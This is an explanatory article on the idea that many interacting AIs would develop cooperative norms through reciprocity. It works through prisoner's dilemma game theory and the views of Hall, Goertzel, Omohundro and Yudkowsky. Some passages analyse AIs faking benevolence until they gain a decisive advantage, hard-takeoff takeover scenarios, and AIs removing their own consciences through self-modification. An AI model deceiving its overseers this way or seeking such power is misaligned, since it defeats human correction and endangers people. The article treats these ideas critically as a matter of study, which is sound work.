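# Reciprocity and Evolved Morality among AIs as a Source of Restraint

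## What is the argument, and what was it meant to answer?

In debates about AI safety, the argument from reciprocity is the idea that a population of many advanced AIs would develop cooperative norms, because agents that deal with one another repeatedly gain more by cooperating than by cheating. Evolutionary theorists give a similar account of how human morality arose. Between about 2000 and 2013, a few people who were building AI systems or writing about their future applied that account to machines: J. Storrs Hall in 2000 and 2007, Mark Waser from 2008, Steve Omohundro in 2009, and Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt in 2012. They were thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's. They hoped that such machines would restrain one another, and most of them hoped that this restraint would also benefit humans.

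The rival view came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky described the features that a benevolent AI would need. He used "Friendly AI" to mean advanced AI whose design makes it act reliably for human benefit.

The heavy emphasis on the design of a single machine came mostly from the "hard takeoff" scenario, in which one AI goes very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Goertzel (2002), who was himself trying to build an AGI, explained that an AI of about human level would rewrite its own code to become more intelligent, which would make it better at improving itself further. Believers in the scenario disagreed about how long this would take, with guesses ranging from minutes or hours to years.

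In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave reasons to expect AI to improve quickly. They thought the bottleneck was software, so by the time somebody found the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many copies of it at high speed. They also thought humans were probably far below the upper limit of intelligence, calling them "the first and possibly dumbest species capable of producing a technological civilization". They acknowledged that returns may diminish once the easy improvements are gone, and that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate. The danger they described comes from indifference rather than malice, because a powerful AI might have other uses for the energy and other scarce resources that humans need to survive.

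If this is right, the first AI to take off would have no equals. Nobody could punish it or refuse to trade with it, so its initial goals would determine what happens. Good relations among AIs would be irrelevant, and the important work would be shaping the AI's goals before the takeoff begins.

### Doubts about guarantees

Several AGI builders thought nobody could meet this requirement. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) expected orders that single out humans for special treatment to fail once machines became smarter than the people who wrote the orders, because the machines would find loopholes or reprogram themselves. Yudkowsky answered the worry about reprogramming by arguing that an AI whose top goal is Friendliness will alter itself only in ways that serve Friendliness. Goertzel did not believe this. In his theory of mind, stable value systems keep their most abstract values at the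 top, and "be good to humans" is rather concrete, so he expected repeated self-modification to overturn it. He admitted that his theory was a hypothesis and that no science existed for estimating the odds. His intuition was that they were very bad, while Yudkowsky, as far as he could tell, thought they were fairly good.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. Waser (2009), in *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objected that humanity was too diverse ever to yield a coherent, ordered set of goals to install. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, added that a mathematical proof of Friendliness would need large advances in several branches of mathematics, a formal definition of a goal that moral philosophers have never managed to formalise, and possibly a formal model of the physical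 environment. They gave up on guaranteeing Friendliness and looked for ways to make it more likely.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to what Yudkowsky and colleagues claimed. They thought it might be possible to guarantee what a machine is trying to do, but not what outcomes it will produce. They wrote that nobody can tell by inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones. Their example for self-modification was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI should likewise keep most goals when it modifies itself, provided it can foresee the effects of its changes. This is a fair reply to Hall's worry about machines that rewrite their orders. It is a weaker reply to Waser's worry, because refusing the pill is good only if the values Gandhi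 already has are good.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010), Goertzel complained that he could find no clear logical statement of the institute's argument, so he had to assemble one himself. In his version, if someone builds an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly architecture, a hard takeoff will probably follow, and the result will probably be a superhuman mind of one of the very many kinds that would not keep humans around. He granted that the argument makes sense to anyone who accepts its premises, but he did not accept them.

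Someone who doubts that any one AI can be made trustworthy, and also doubts that one AI will suddenly become far more powerful than the rest, might naturally look to other AIs to restrain it. Human societies also function without a guarantee that every citizen is trustworthy.

### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

The theoretical support for this hope comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each pick one of two moves without knowing the other's pick. To cooperate is to do your part; to defect is to exploit the other side. With the usual payoffs the game looks like this, your points first in each cell:

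| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does. Both players can see this, so they both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Hall thought that in many dealings among social animals, the best choice for the individual similarly conflicts with the best choice for the group, and that moral codes exist partly to make people choose against their apparent self-interest.

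Cooperation can score higher when the game is repeated. Suppose the two players meet ten times without knowing which meeting is the last, and one plays "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. If the other player also plays tit-for-tat, each earns 3 points a round, for a total of 30. If the other player always defects, that player earns 5 points in the first round but only 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14.

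Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how it has treated you. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to its reputation for how it has treated others, so an agent that cheats one partner is also treated worse by agents it meets later.

The argument extends from pairs to whole populations through the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is one that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace. A lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 14 points per partner while they earn 30 from one another, so if success determines who gets copied, defection does not spread. Tit-for-tat is not stable in the strictest sense, however, because a player who cooperates unconditionally also earns 30 and can drift into the population. Defection is stable too. Among players who always defect, everyone earns 10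 points per partner, and a lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 because it loses a point by cooperating on the first move. The payoffs alone don't determine whether a population ends up cooperating or defecting, and a large part of the theory of cooperation is about how it gets from defection to cooperation.

### The argument in five premises

The versions of the argument share a structure, though none is set out as a list. Separating the steps makes the disputes easier to follow.

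1. There will be many AIs, of roughly similar power.
2. They will meet repeatedly, and they will be able to recognise one another.
3. Under those conditions AIs that cooperate will do better than AIs that defect.
4. Selection among the AIs, or reasoning by them, will turn this advantage into norms.
5. The norms will restrain harmful conduct, including conduct toward humans.

The possibility of a hard takeoff challenges premise 1. If one AI pulls far ahead, no near-equals remain to restrain it. Goertzel and Pitt concede that a society of AGIs "is no protection against a single member undergoing a 'hard takeoff'" while its ethics shift. Their best hope is that the takeoff would be slow enough for the others to respond in time. Having many AIs is not enough to secure the premise either. The many fast copies that the Singularity Institute imagined would all run the same program, and if they also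 shared one goal, they would behave as a single party.

Omohundro (2009), in *Creating a Cooperative Future*, tried to relax the requirement that agents have similar power. Posing a hard problem generally takes less computation than solving one (assuming a widely believed but unproved conjecture in computer science), so a weak agent might make predicting and fighting it too much work for a strong one. Omohundro said this "appears to allow some range of weaker entities to coexist with stronger entities". How wide that range is matters, and his slides present the coexistence of unequal powers as an open question.

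Deception threatens both premises 2 and 3. Yudkowsky and colleagues pointed out that unsafe AIs might "actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", since their makers would otherwise destroy them and they could then achieve nothing. Such an AI would have a spotless record, so its partners could recognise it and still learn nothing about what it would do once it held a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all the other agents together. At that point it would also no longer have this reason to cooperate, because the cheat's score of 14 points in the ten-round game depends on others being able to retaliate in the nine remaining rounds.

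Premise 4 needs a reason why the better of the two stable conditions would prevail. In *Ethics as an Attractor*, Goertzel (2008) claimed only that a society which almost has ethics will come to have it. An attractor, a term he borrowed from the study of dynamical systems, is a condition toward which a system moves once it is close enough. Other attractors with very different properties may exist, and a society that starts near one of those will move toward it instead. There is also a worry about what selection favors. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected that AIs that developed under evolutionary pressure would value reproduction above all and devote resources to it before devoting any to humans. This is compatible with a good deal of cooperation among the AIs, but it weakens the inference from their cooperation to human safety.

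That step, premise 5, looks the least secure because premises 1 to 4 do not mention humans. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) had already traced the long trend toward equal rights to two facts about people, their roughly equal intelligence and their evolved social feelings, and noted that machines much more intelligent than humans would end that equality. He proposed a political remedy, regulating the motives that designers give to machines. Goertzel applied the problem to reciprocity three years later. He suggested that in a society of two groups with radically different abilities, members of each group would probably treat each other ethically, while the stronger group exploited the weaker. Humans would then be outsiders, affected by the AIs' conduct but unable to reward or punish it.

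### Three versions

The phrase "AIs will develop norms" covers three different claims, and they do not stand or fall together.

In the evolutionary version of the argument, norms arise by selection, without anyone intending them. Hall believed that consciences would appear among AIs this way over the long run. But he expected that most of the many AI societies would die out after wasting their strength fighting one another, and that the survivors would be those that had accumulated sound morals at random. "Personally I don't want to wait", he wrote, and he recommended building consciences into machines instead. He was more hopeful in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, where he contrasted the growth of a better-than-human morality with the hard-takeoff story, in which a psychopathic AI seizes everything at once.

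Waser's version relies on intelligence. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), Waser presented ethics as an attractor for intelligent behaviour as such, and he held that humans act badly because they lack foresight and intelligence. On this view, a capable enough agent with goals of its own would work out that cooperation serves them. In principle, a single agent could reach that conclusion by reasoning, without generations of failed societies. The result might be called instrumental benevolence, good behaviour that an agent keeps up because it serves the agent's other goals. This version is therefore the most exposed to the question of what happens when good behaviour no longer serves those goals. Hall also relied on it when he said that any AI at least as smart as humans should see that a conscience is worth having.

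Omohundro's proposal and Goertzel and Pitt's require less, because designers build in the norms at the start and the community only has to maintain them. Omohundro assumed a mixed world in which some AIs are cooperative by design and some are not. He wanted social contracts that the participants enforce and that hold up against malice, collusion and accidental runaway. Goertzel and Pitt pictured a society of AGIs with roughly similar ethics, in which the others can correct any member that goes "off the rails". Premise 4 matters much less in this version because the norms don't have to emerge. However, it also brings back part of the problem that all three had hoped to avoid. The community can correct a member that departs from the common standard, but if the designers made the same mistake in every member, the community will treat the mistake as the standard.

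## How does reciprocity make cooperation pay?

The AI writers borrowed their theory from evolutionary biology and political science, where it began as an explanation of how helping others could survive natural selection. Suppose some animals give up a little fitness to help others, while the rest accept help and never give any. In any mixed population, the animals that never help leave more offspring. *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) points out that selection then removes the helpers, even though a population of only helpers would have the highest average fitness.

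Helping relatives is one way around this, because relatives share genes. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed another, for unrelated animals, in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). An animal can gain by helping a stranger if the stranger later returns the favour, and selection can work against cheats who don't. His examples were animals that clean other species, birds' warning calls, and humans. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe a later experiment on flycatchers, small birds that drive off owls together. In it, 32 pairs could each help either neighbours who had earlier helped them against an owl or neighbours who had not. Thirty pairs went to the neighbours who had helped them, and two stayed at their nests.

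### Axelrod's tournaments

Trivers's model did not show which way of returning favours works best. To find out, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) reports that 14 programs entered the first tournament. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose its moves at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each, and two that never cooperated would score 200 each. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto won with tit-for-tat, the simplest program entered, which averaged 504 points.

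The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, ignoring the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other programs averaged 401. The nice programs did well largely because they earned close to 600 points when they played one another. A more forgiving program than tit-for-tat would have won the tournament. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after the opponent has defected twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as an example of how to write an entry, but nobody submitted it.

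Axelrod received 62 entries from six countries for the second tournament, all from contestants who had read his analysis of the first. This time every round had a small chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the end. Tit-for-tat won again. The biologist John Maynard Smith submitted tit-for-two-tats, but it came only 24th, because some contestants had written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of these, TESTER, defected on the first move to test its opponent's response. If the opponent retaliated, TESTER switched to tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it soon settled into defecting every other round. It never defected twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliated. However, TESTER finished 46th because it did badly against programs that did retaliate.

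Axelrod then simulated later generations, letting each program's share of the population grow or shrink according to its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. When those programs died out, HARRINGTON did too. After 1,000 generations, tit-for-tat was the most common program and was still growing fastest.

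These results depend on which strategies enter. Axelrod proved that, when the future matters enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) describes a far larger tournament that included every strategy its organisers could get. Tit-for-tat did not win, and the best program from Axelrod's second tournament finished 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen had been trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The tournaments are good evidence that reciprocity can do well among many kinds of opponent, but weaker evidence for tit-for-tat in particular.

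### How much the future has to matter

A player who cheats gains points now but loses points later, so tit-for-tat can deter cheating only if players care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is below 1 because players may prefer points sooner and because the relationship may end. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. One point in every round forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), which in this case is 10.

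Suppose everybody in a population plays tit-for-tat. Someone who does the same gets 3 points in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Someone who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

A player can also cheat by alternately defecting and cooperating. Tit-for-tat responds one round late, so this player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperating every round is at least as good when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. Tit-for-tat remembers only one move, and Axelrod showed that if neither of these two patterns can beat it, no strategy can, so the threshold is 2/3.

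| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

The table gives a player's total against tit-for-tat. At 0.6 permanent defection already fails, but alternating still pays slightly better than cooperating.

Reciprocity can sustain cooperation without friendship. In the First World War, soldiers in opposing trenches often avoided killing each other as long as the other side did the same, against their generals' orders. Axelrod attributed this to the same small units facing each other for long periods. δ can also fall, and a partner can lose others' cooperation just by looking weak. When a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers may refuse to pay, claiming that the goods were late or faulty, because they no longer expect to do business with it.

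Defection remains stable at every value of δ. Axelrod's solution was for cooperators to arrive in groups. If δ is 0.9, defectors score 10 points against one another. A tit-for-tat player scores 9 against a defector and 30 against another tit-for-tat player, so it outscores the defectors if more than 1 in 21 of its meetings, about 5%, are with its own kind. Arriving in a group doesn't help defectors invade a population of tit-for-tat players that can already resist a lone defector, because defectors score little against one another. This asymmetry is a reason to expect cooperation to win in the long run, but the first cooperators have to meet one another more often than they would by chance.

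### Costs, benefits and reputations

In Nowak's simpler version of the condition for reciprocity, helping costs the helper *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*, and *w* is the chance that the two will meet for another round. On average they will play 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. Two tit-for-tat players each gain *b* − *c* per round, while someone who defects against tit-for-tat gains *b* once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation therefore holds if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*.

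If a favour takes 1 point from the giver and gives 3 to the receiver, cooperation does better than defection only when the chance of another round is more than 1/3. With a chance of 1/2, two tit-for-tat players expect two rounds and gain 4 points each, more than the defector's 3. With a chance of 1/4, they expect one and a third rounds and gain about 2.7 points each, so defecting does better. Permanent defection and alternating defection stop beating cooperation at the same threshold because a favour always takes and gives the same number of points, whatever the other player does.

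The condition for indirect reciprocity has the same form. Players may never meet again, but cooperators help anyone they don't know to be a defector. The chance of knowing someone's reputation is *q*. A cooperator gives a favour for each one it gets, so it gains *b* − *c*. A defector receives help only from those who don't know its reputation, so it gains *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Cooperation holds if *q* > *c*/*b*. With the same favour as before, if players know reputations half the time, a cooperator gains 2 points and a defector 1.5. If they know reputations only a quarter of the time, the defector gains 2.25 and does better.

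Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. Indirect reciprocity lets strangers cooperate, but it requires them to follow what others do and tell each other about it, which among humans takes language. Direct reciprocity requires each partner to be able to help the other by more than the helper loses, so it doesn't protect a partner with nothing to offer. Both of Nowak's conditions apply to a population in which cooperation is already common. The conditions for cooperation to take over when it starts out rare are somewhat stricter.

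### When everyone knows the last round

So far we have assumed that the players don't know which round will be the last. If two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth, because there is no later round in which to benefit from it. Since both will defect in the tenth whatever happens in the ninth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

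Players often don't behave this way. The best programs in Axelrod's first tournament cooperated until almost the end, even though the contestants knew that each game would last 200 rounds. In *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, Omohundro mentions a study in which 40% of human players cooperated. But he wanted a reason to expect cooperation from fully rational machines, and found one in the work of the game theorist Abraham Neyman.

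In *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), Neyman treated the players as finite automata, machines with a limited number of internal states. The best reply to tit-for-tat in a game of N rounds is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. To do this, a machine has to count the rounds, which takes about N states. As Omohundro presents the result, two machines with fewer than N states can cooperate throughout by playing tit-for-tat. Machines with many more states can still get close to full cooperation in a long game by first exchanging long sequences of moves that serve as "calling cards". Storing these sequences uses up the memory they would need for a later defection.

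Real computers can get around the simpler version of this limit. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ states, so ten bits are enough to count 1,000 rounds. Omohundro knew this, and suggested charging machines for memory and computation instead. He thought the charge for counting the rounds would then exceed what a machine could gain by cheating in the last one, and concluded that tit-for-tat is the dominant strategy.

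That conclusion is too strong, because a dominant strategy is the best one whatever the other player does, and tit-for-tat loses a point in the first round against a player who always defects. If using memory counts against a strategy, tit-for-tat is not even the best reply to itself, because always cooperating earns the same points without using memory. Omohundro's argument also depends on the last round being worth no more than the others. A ten-bit counter may not justify the memory it uses for 2 extra points, but it easily would if the final defection brought 2,000.

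### Mistakes

Tit-for-tat also has trouble with accidents. In the first tournament it played against JOSS, a program that copied it except that one time in ten it defected after the opponent cooperated. On the sixth move JOSS defected without provocation. Tit-for-tat retaliated on the seventh, JOSS retaliated on the eighth, and they kept taking turns defecting. On the 25th move JOSS made another unprovoked defection, and from then on both defected every time. Tit-for-tat finished with 236 points and JOSS with 241, although each could have scored 600.

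Accidental defections can do the same damage as JOSS's programmed ones. If two tit-for-tat players each occasionally make the wrong move by accident, one mistake during mutual cooperation starts them taking turns defecting. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, and a mistake during mutual defection returns them to taking turns. In the long run, they spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, half taking turns, and a quarter in mutual defection. Taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 points a round, so their overall average is 2.25, the same as if they chose their moves by tossing coins. Making mistakes rarer slows these changes but does not alter the long-run average.

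Players can recover from mistakes by forgiving some defections. Nowak describes generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the giver of a favour loses and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, the strategy forgives two defections out of three. Another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, corrects mistakes by repeating its last move if that move scored well and changing it if not. When both players use it and one defects by accident, the victim scores 0 and switches to defecting, while the offender scores 5 and keeps defecting. Both then score 1, so both switch back to cooperating.

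Win-stay, lose-shift does badly against permanent defectors because it tries cooperating again every second round. Nowak therefore argues that tit-for-tat is good at getting cooperation started where almost everybody defects, while win-stay, lose-shift is better at keeping it going afterwards.

### Is tit-for-tat stable?

Axelrod proved in his book that if δ is high enough, tit-for-tat is "collectively stable", which means that no single newcomer can score higher than the players already there. This does not keep out newcomers who score the same, such as unconditional cooperators. Collective stability is therefore weaker than evolutionary stability, which people often attribute to tit-for-tat. *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation*, a 2019 article from the University of Michigan's Ford School, repeats this stronger claim.

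In *No Pure Strategy Is Evolutionarily Stable in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (1987), Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum showed that this problem is general. A pure strategy never chooses at random. If future rounds matter enough, every pure strategy can be invaded by some mixture of rare newcomers.

Suppose a population of tit-for-tat players also includes a few who play tit-for-two-tats and a few who play suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat and a suspicious player take turns defecting. Tit-for-two-tats does not retaliate against the first defection, so it and a suspicious player cooperate from then on. If δ is 0.9, tit-for-tat earns about 23.7 points against a suspicious player and tit-for-two-tats earns 27. Both earn 30 against everyone else. Tit-for-two-tats therefore scores higher overall as long as a few suspicious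 players remain, and mutations or mistakes can keep supplying them.

In this example one cooperative strategy replaces another, and little harm results. But the new population is more forgiving, so a program like TESTER can exploit it. Cooperation can therefore last a long time and still break down without any change in the payoffs.

### Unfair arrangements

Stable cooperation need not be fair. According to game theory's folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means more than 1 point a round, which a player can always secure by defecting.

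Suppose Ann and Bob agree that Bob will always cooperate while Ann defects every second round, and that if either breaks the agreement, both will defect from then on. Ann averages 4 points a round and Bob averages 1.5. If δ is 0.9, Bob still does best by keeping the agreement. In a round where both are supposed to cooperate, keeping it is worth about 15.8 points to him and breaking it is worth 14. Reciprocity sustains this unequal agreement just as it would an equal one.

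William Press and Freeman Dyson found that one player can impose such terms without any agreement. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), they described extortion strategies, which fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, and in one of their examples the extortioner's gain above that level is always three times its partner's. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after both have cooperated, 1/2 after only it has cooperated, 7/26 after only the partner has cooperated, and never after both have defected. The partner maximizes its own score by cooperating every time, which gives it about 1.9 points a round and the extortioner about 3.7.

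Evolution partly limits extortion, because extortioners do badly against each other. When two meet, each tries to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything beyond the 1 point a round they get for mutual defection. As extortion spreads, extortioners meet one another more often and do worse. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze made this point in *Evolutionary Instability of Zero-Determinant Strategies Demonstrates That Winning Is Not Everything* (2013). Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, in *From Extortion to Generosity, Evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), found that large populations tend to move from extortion to generous strategies, in which a player accepts a smaller share than their partner when the two don't fully cooperate.

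This is reassuring only where extortioners meet other extortioners. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2013) that extortion can persist in very small populations. It also does well when two separate populations play against each other, because extortioners then never meet each other.

### From reciprocity to morality

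Trivers had already suggested that reciprocity shaped human emotions. In his account, gratitude leads people to return favours, guilt to make up for cheating, and moral anger to act against cheats. The biologist Richard Alexander extended the idea to moral codes in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). He thought indirect reciprocity was central, because people watch how others behave and later decide whether to deal with them. Nowak cites him for the claim that indirect reciprocity leads to the evolution of morality.

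The anthropologist Christopher Boehm placed more emphasis on the group's role. In *Moral Origins* (2012), he argued that bands of hunter-gatherers shamed, expelled and sometimes killed bullies and cheats, and that over many generations this favoured people who could control themselves. On this account, conscience began as a way to avoid punishment by adopting the group's rules as one's own.

These accounts explain why people care so much about gossip and why they usually feel more obligation to associates than to strangers. They are less able to explain why people give help that nobody sees and nobody can repay. The usual answer is that the feelings behind such help evolved in small groups, where secrets were hard to keep and most people met again, and that these feelings still operate when those conditions are absent. This is plausible, but it makes unseen kindness a by-product of human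 history, and an agent that calculated the payoff each time would have no reason to show it.

Reciprocity also has difficulty explaining the content of morality. By the folk theorem, it can support a very wide range of rules, including some that are bad for everyone outside the group. Axelrod mentions firms that cooperate to keep prices high and most forms of corruption, which work well for the participants. Slaveholders could likewise deal honestly with one another for generations. The people who campaigned to abolish slavery, or later for laws against cruelty to animals, were asking for consideration for those who had little or no power to return it. Neither *w* > *c*/*b* nor *q* > *c*/*b* gives a group a reason to grant it.

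## Why did J. Storrs Hall expect machines to develop a conscience?

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thought reciprocity only partly explains why humans have consciences. In his theory, moral codes spread because the societies that obey them prosper, even when obedience goes against what individual members want. He expected machines that live among other machines to need something similar. But he did not want to wait for evolution to supply it, and his proposals depend on evolution less than his theory suggests.

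### Rules that help the group

Hall compared moral codes to grammars. Children learn their native language without studying its rules, because their brains have structures that prepare them for it. Hall proposed that people also have an "ethical instinct", a readiness to learn and obey the moral code of those around them. Codes differ between cultures, as languages do, but the brain limits how much they can differ.

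The instinct does not supply the rules themselves, which Hall thought could begin almost at random and then evolve. A society with a helpful rule may grow, conquer its neighbours or attract imitators, which spreads the rule. Useless rules can survive alongside the helpful ones. If the rules people pick up do more good than harm on average, natural selection may also favour genes for following rules and killing those who break them.

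Hall thought a society gains from rules that its members would not choose for themselves, partly because many dealings resemble the prisoner's dilemma and partly because people before modern science did not understand many effects of their actions. If a village forbids planting the same field every year, each farmer loses a harvest now and then, but the soil stays fertile, even if nobody in the village knows why. Hall concluded that "the codes are smarter than the people are". He distrusted attempts to rewrite them because he thought people usually begin by making the rules suit themselves.

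However, a more intelligent agent may still need a conscience just as much to override its self-interest, even if it has less need of one to make up for its ignorance. An AI that understands soil can work out when to leave a field empty, so it doesn't need the village's rule. But understanding the prisoner's dilemma does not remove the temptation to defect, and two players who understand a single round perfectly will both defect.

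Evolutionary accounts of morality also disagree about how specific the human instinct is. Curry's *Morality as Natural History* describes adaptations for four kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, coordinating for mutual benefit, reciprocity, and settling conflicts. The instinct Hall describes is more general and can absorb, within broad limits, whatever code a society has. A machine with such an instinct would learn a bad code as readily as a good one, so much would depend on its teachers.

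### Why Hall did not want to wait

In 2000, Hall predicted that AIs left alone would become moral in the long run, after many AI societies had risen and fallen. He did not predict that this would happen in time to make them safe. He counted any working set of rules as a machine, including governments and corporations, and corporations were his example of how slow the process could be. They had competed with one another for a long time, but he saw no sign that they had "ethical organs" that made them follow moral standards against their own interests. He thought they wasted much of their effort fighting each other, as the early AI societies would.

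He therefore wanted designers to build in a conscience from the start. *Beyond AI* defined this as both innate moral machinery and an ethic inherited from a culture. He called an AI without these a "superhuman psychopath" and thought somebody would almost certainly build one within about two decades. His reasons were that corporations and armed forces paid for much of the most advanced research, and that armed forces do not want machines that question orders.

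Hall returned to the subject in *Evolving altruism*, a blog post for the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. Responding to fears that evolution among AIs would be as violent as evolution among animals, he argued that intelligent creatures can set up incentives that solve some of the problems of blind evolution. He quoted the preface to his book, a letter to future AIs. In it, he tells them that they would evolve morality in the long run, and hopes that they will learn from the human example and save themselves "a lot of conflict and carnage".

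Evolution therefore plays a smaller part in Hall's argument than it first appears to. It explains why humans have consciences, and it gives some reason to think a conscience would be useful to other social creatures. But human designers would put the conscience into the machines. Evolution would then only have to preserve it, and Hall thought a morality like ours should be stable among AIs that start with it and live in an environment like ours.

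That is a sensible use of the theory of repeated games. Cooperation and defection can both be stable, so a population's starting point matters a great deal, and designers can choose it. Hall's condition about the environment is harder to meet. He went on to say that the AIs' environment would differ significantly from ours.

### What would survive self-modification?

A built-in conscience is useless if the AI later removes it. Hall addressed this problem in a lecture to the Terasem Movement on 10 December 2006, at a colloquium on the law of future persons. He used a simple model of a mind with two parts. A "world model" predicts the result of each possible action, and a "utility function" ranks the results. The machine takes the action with the best predicted result, much as a chess program does.

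An AI can improve its world model by checking its predictions against what happens. It can't test its utility function this way, because it can judge new values only by its old ones. Hall repeated the model in a later chapter, *Ethics for Self-Improving Machines* (2011), and added that an agent without consistent preferences would accept a series of trades that left it worse off by its own standards.

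Yudkowsky would reply that an AI that judges new values by its old ones will keep the old ones, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. Hall was less confident, because he thought an AI's understanding might change so much that its original ideas of good and bad no longer applied to the world as it now saw it. Children go through something like this when they outgrow the belief that everything is theirs. Hall wanted machines to be capable of the same moral growth, so he looked for "invariants" rather than trying to fix their values permanently. In mathematics, invariants are properties that stay the same while the thing that has them changes.

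One of his invariants was the love of knowledge, because better knowledge helps with any goal. Another was a long planning horizon. Hall gave the example of early chess programs, which looked only a few moves ahead and would take a pawn with the queen without noticing that they would lose the queen on the next move. An AI that has learned to look further ahead has no reason to stop. Hall also expected AIs to keep their understanding of economics and game theory, and their ability to guarantee their good behaviour to others. He even included self-interest, because a community can reward and punish an agent that cares what happens to it.

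These traits would probably last because they help with almost any goal. Even an AI that wanted to exploit its neighbours would want knowledge and long-term plans, and it would benefit from being able to win their trust. Conscience is not on Hall's list, so he needed a further step, from an AI that has these traits to one that behaves well because it sees that good behaviour is in its interest. This is instrumental benevolence, and it lasts only as long as the AI keeps reaching that conclusion.

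In his letter to the AIs, Hall warned that they would feel a great temptation to bypass their consciences. He told them that it is better to have a conscience in a society where everyone has one than to be a psychopath in a society of psychopaths. In the prisoner's dilemma, this compares the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation with the 1 point each gets from mutual defection. It leaves out the psychopath in a society where everyone else has a conscience, who gets 5. Hall left out the same case in his book when he asked readers to choose between a world where everyone has to be honest and one where everyone can cheat. Most people would choose the honest world, but an agent already living there has to choose whether to cheat while everyone else stays honest.

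Hall answered that AIs could prove to one another that they would not cheat, for instance by publishing the code of their utility functions. If they can, nobody will cooperate with the lone psychopath. But if AIs can't prove this, his letter gives a capable AI little reason to keep its own conscience, though it has reason to want everyone else to have one.

### The moral ladder

Hall also thought that AIs could learn from Axelrod's tournaments. In his Terasem lecture, he said that the strategy that succeeds in a given population is often slightly nicer than the others. As it spreads, the population becomes nicer, and a still nicer strategy can then succeed. If the nicest strategies had been there at the beginning, the others would have exploited them until they died out. Hall called this pattern the "moral ladder". An AI could read about it instead of discovering it by trial and error, then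 look for other AIs that were nicer than average and cooperate with them.

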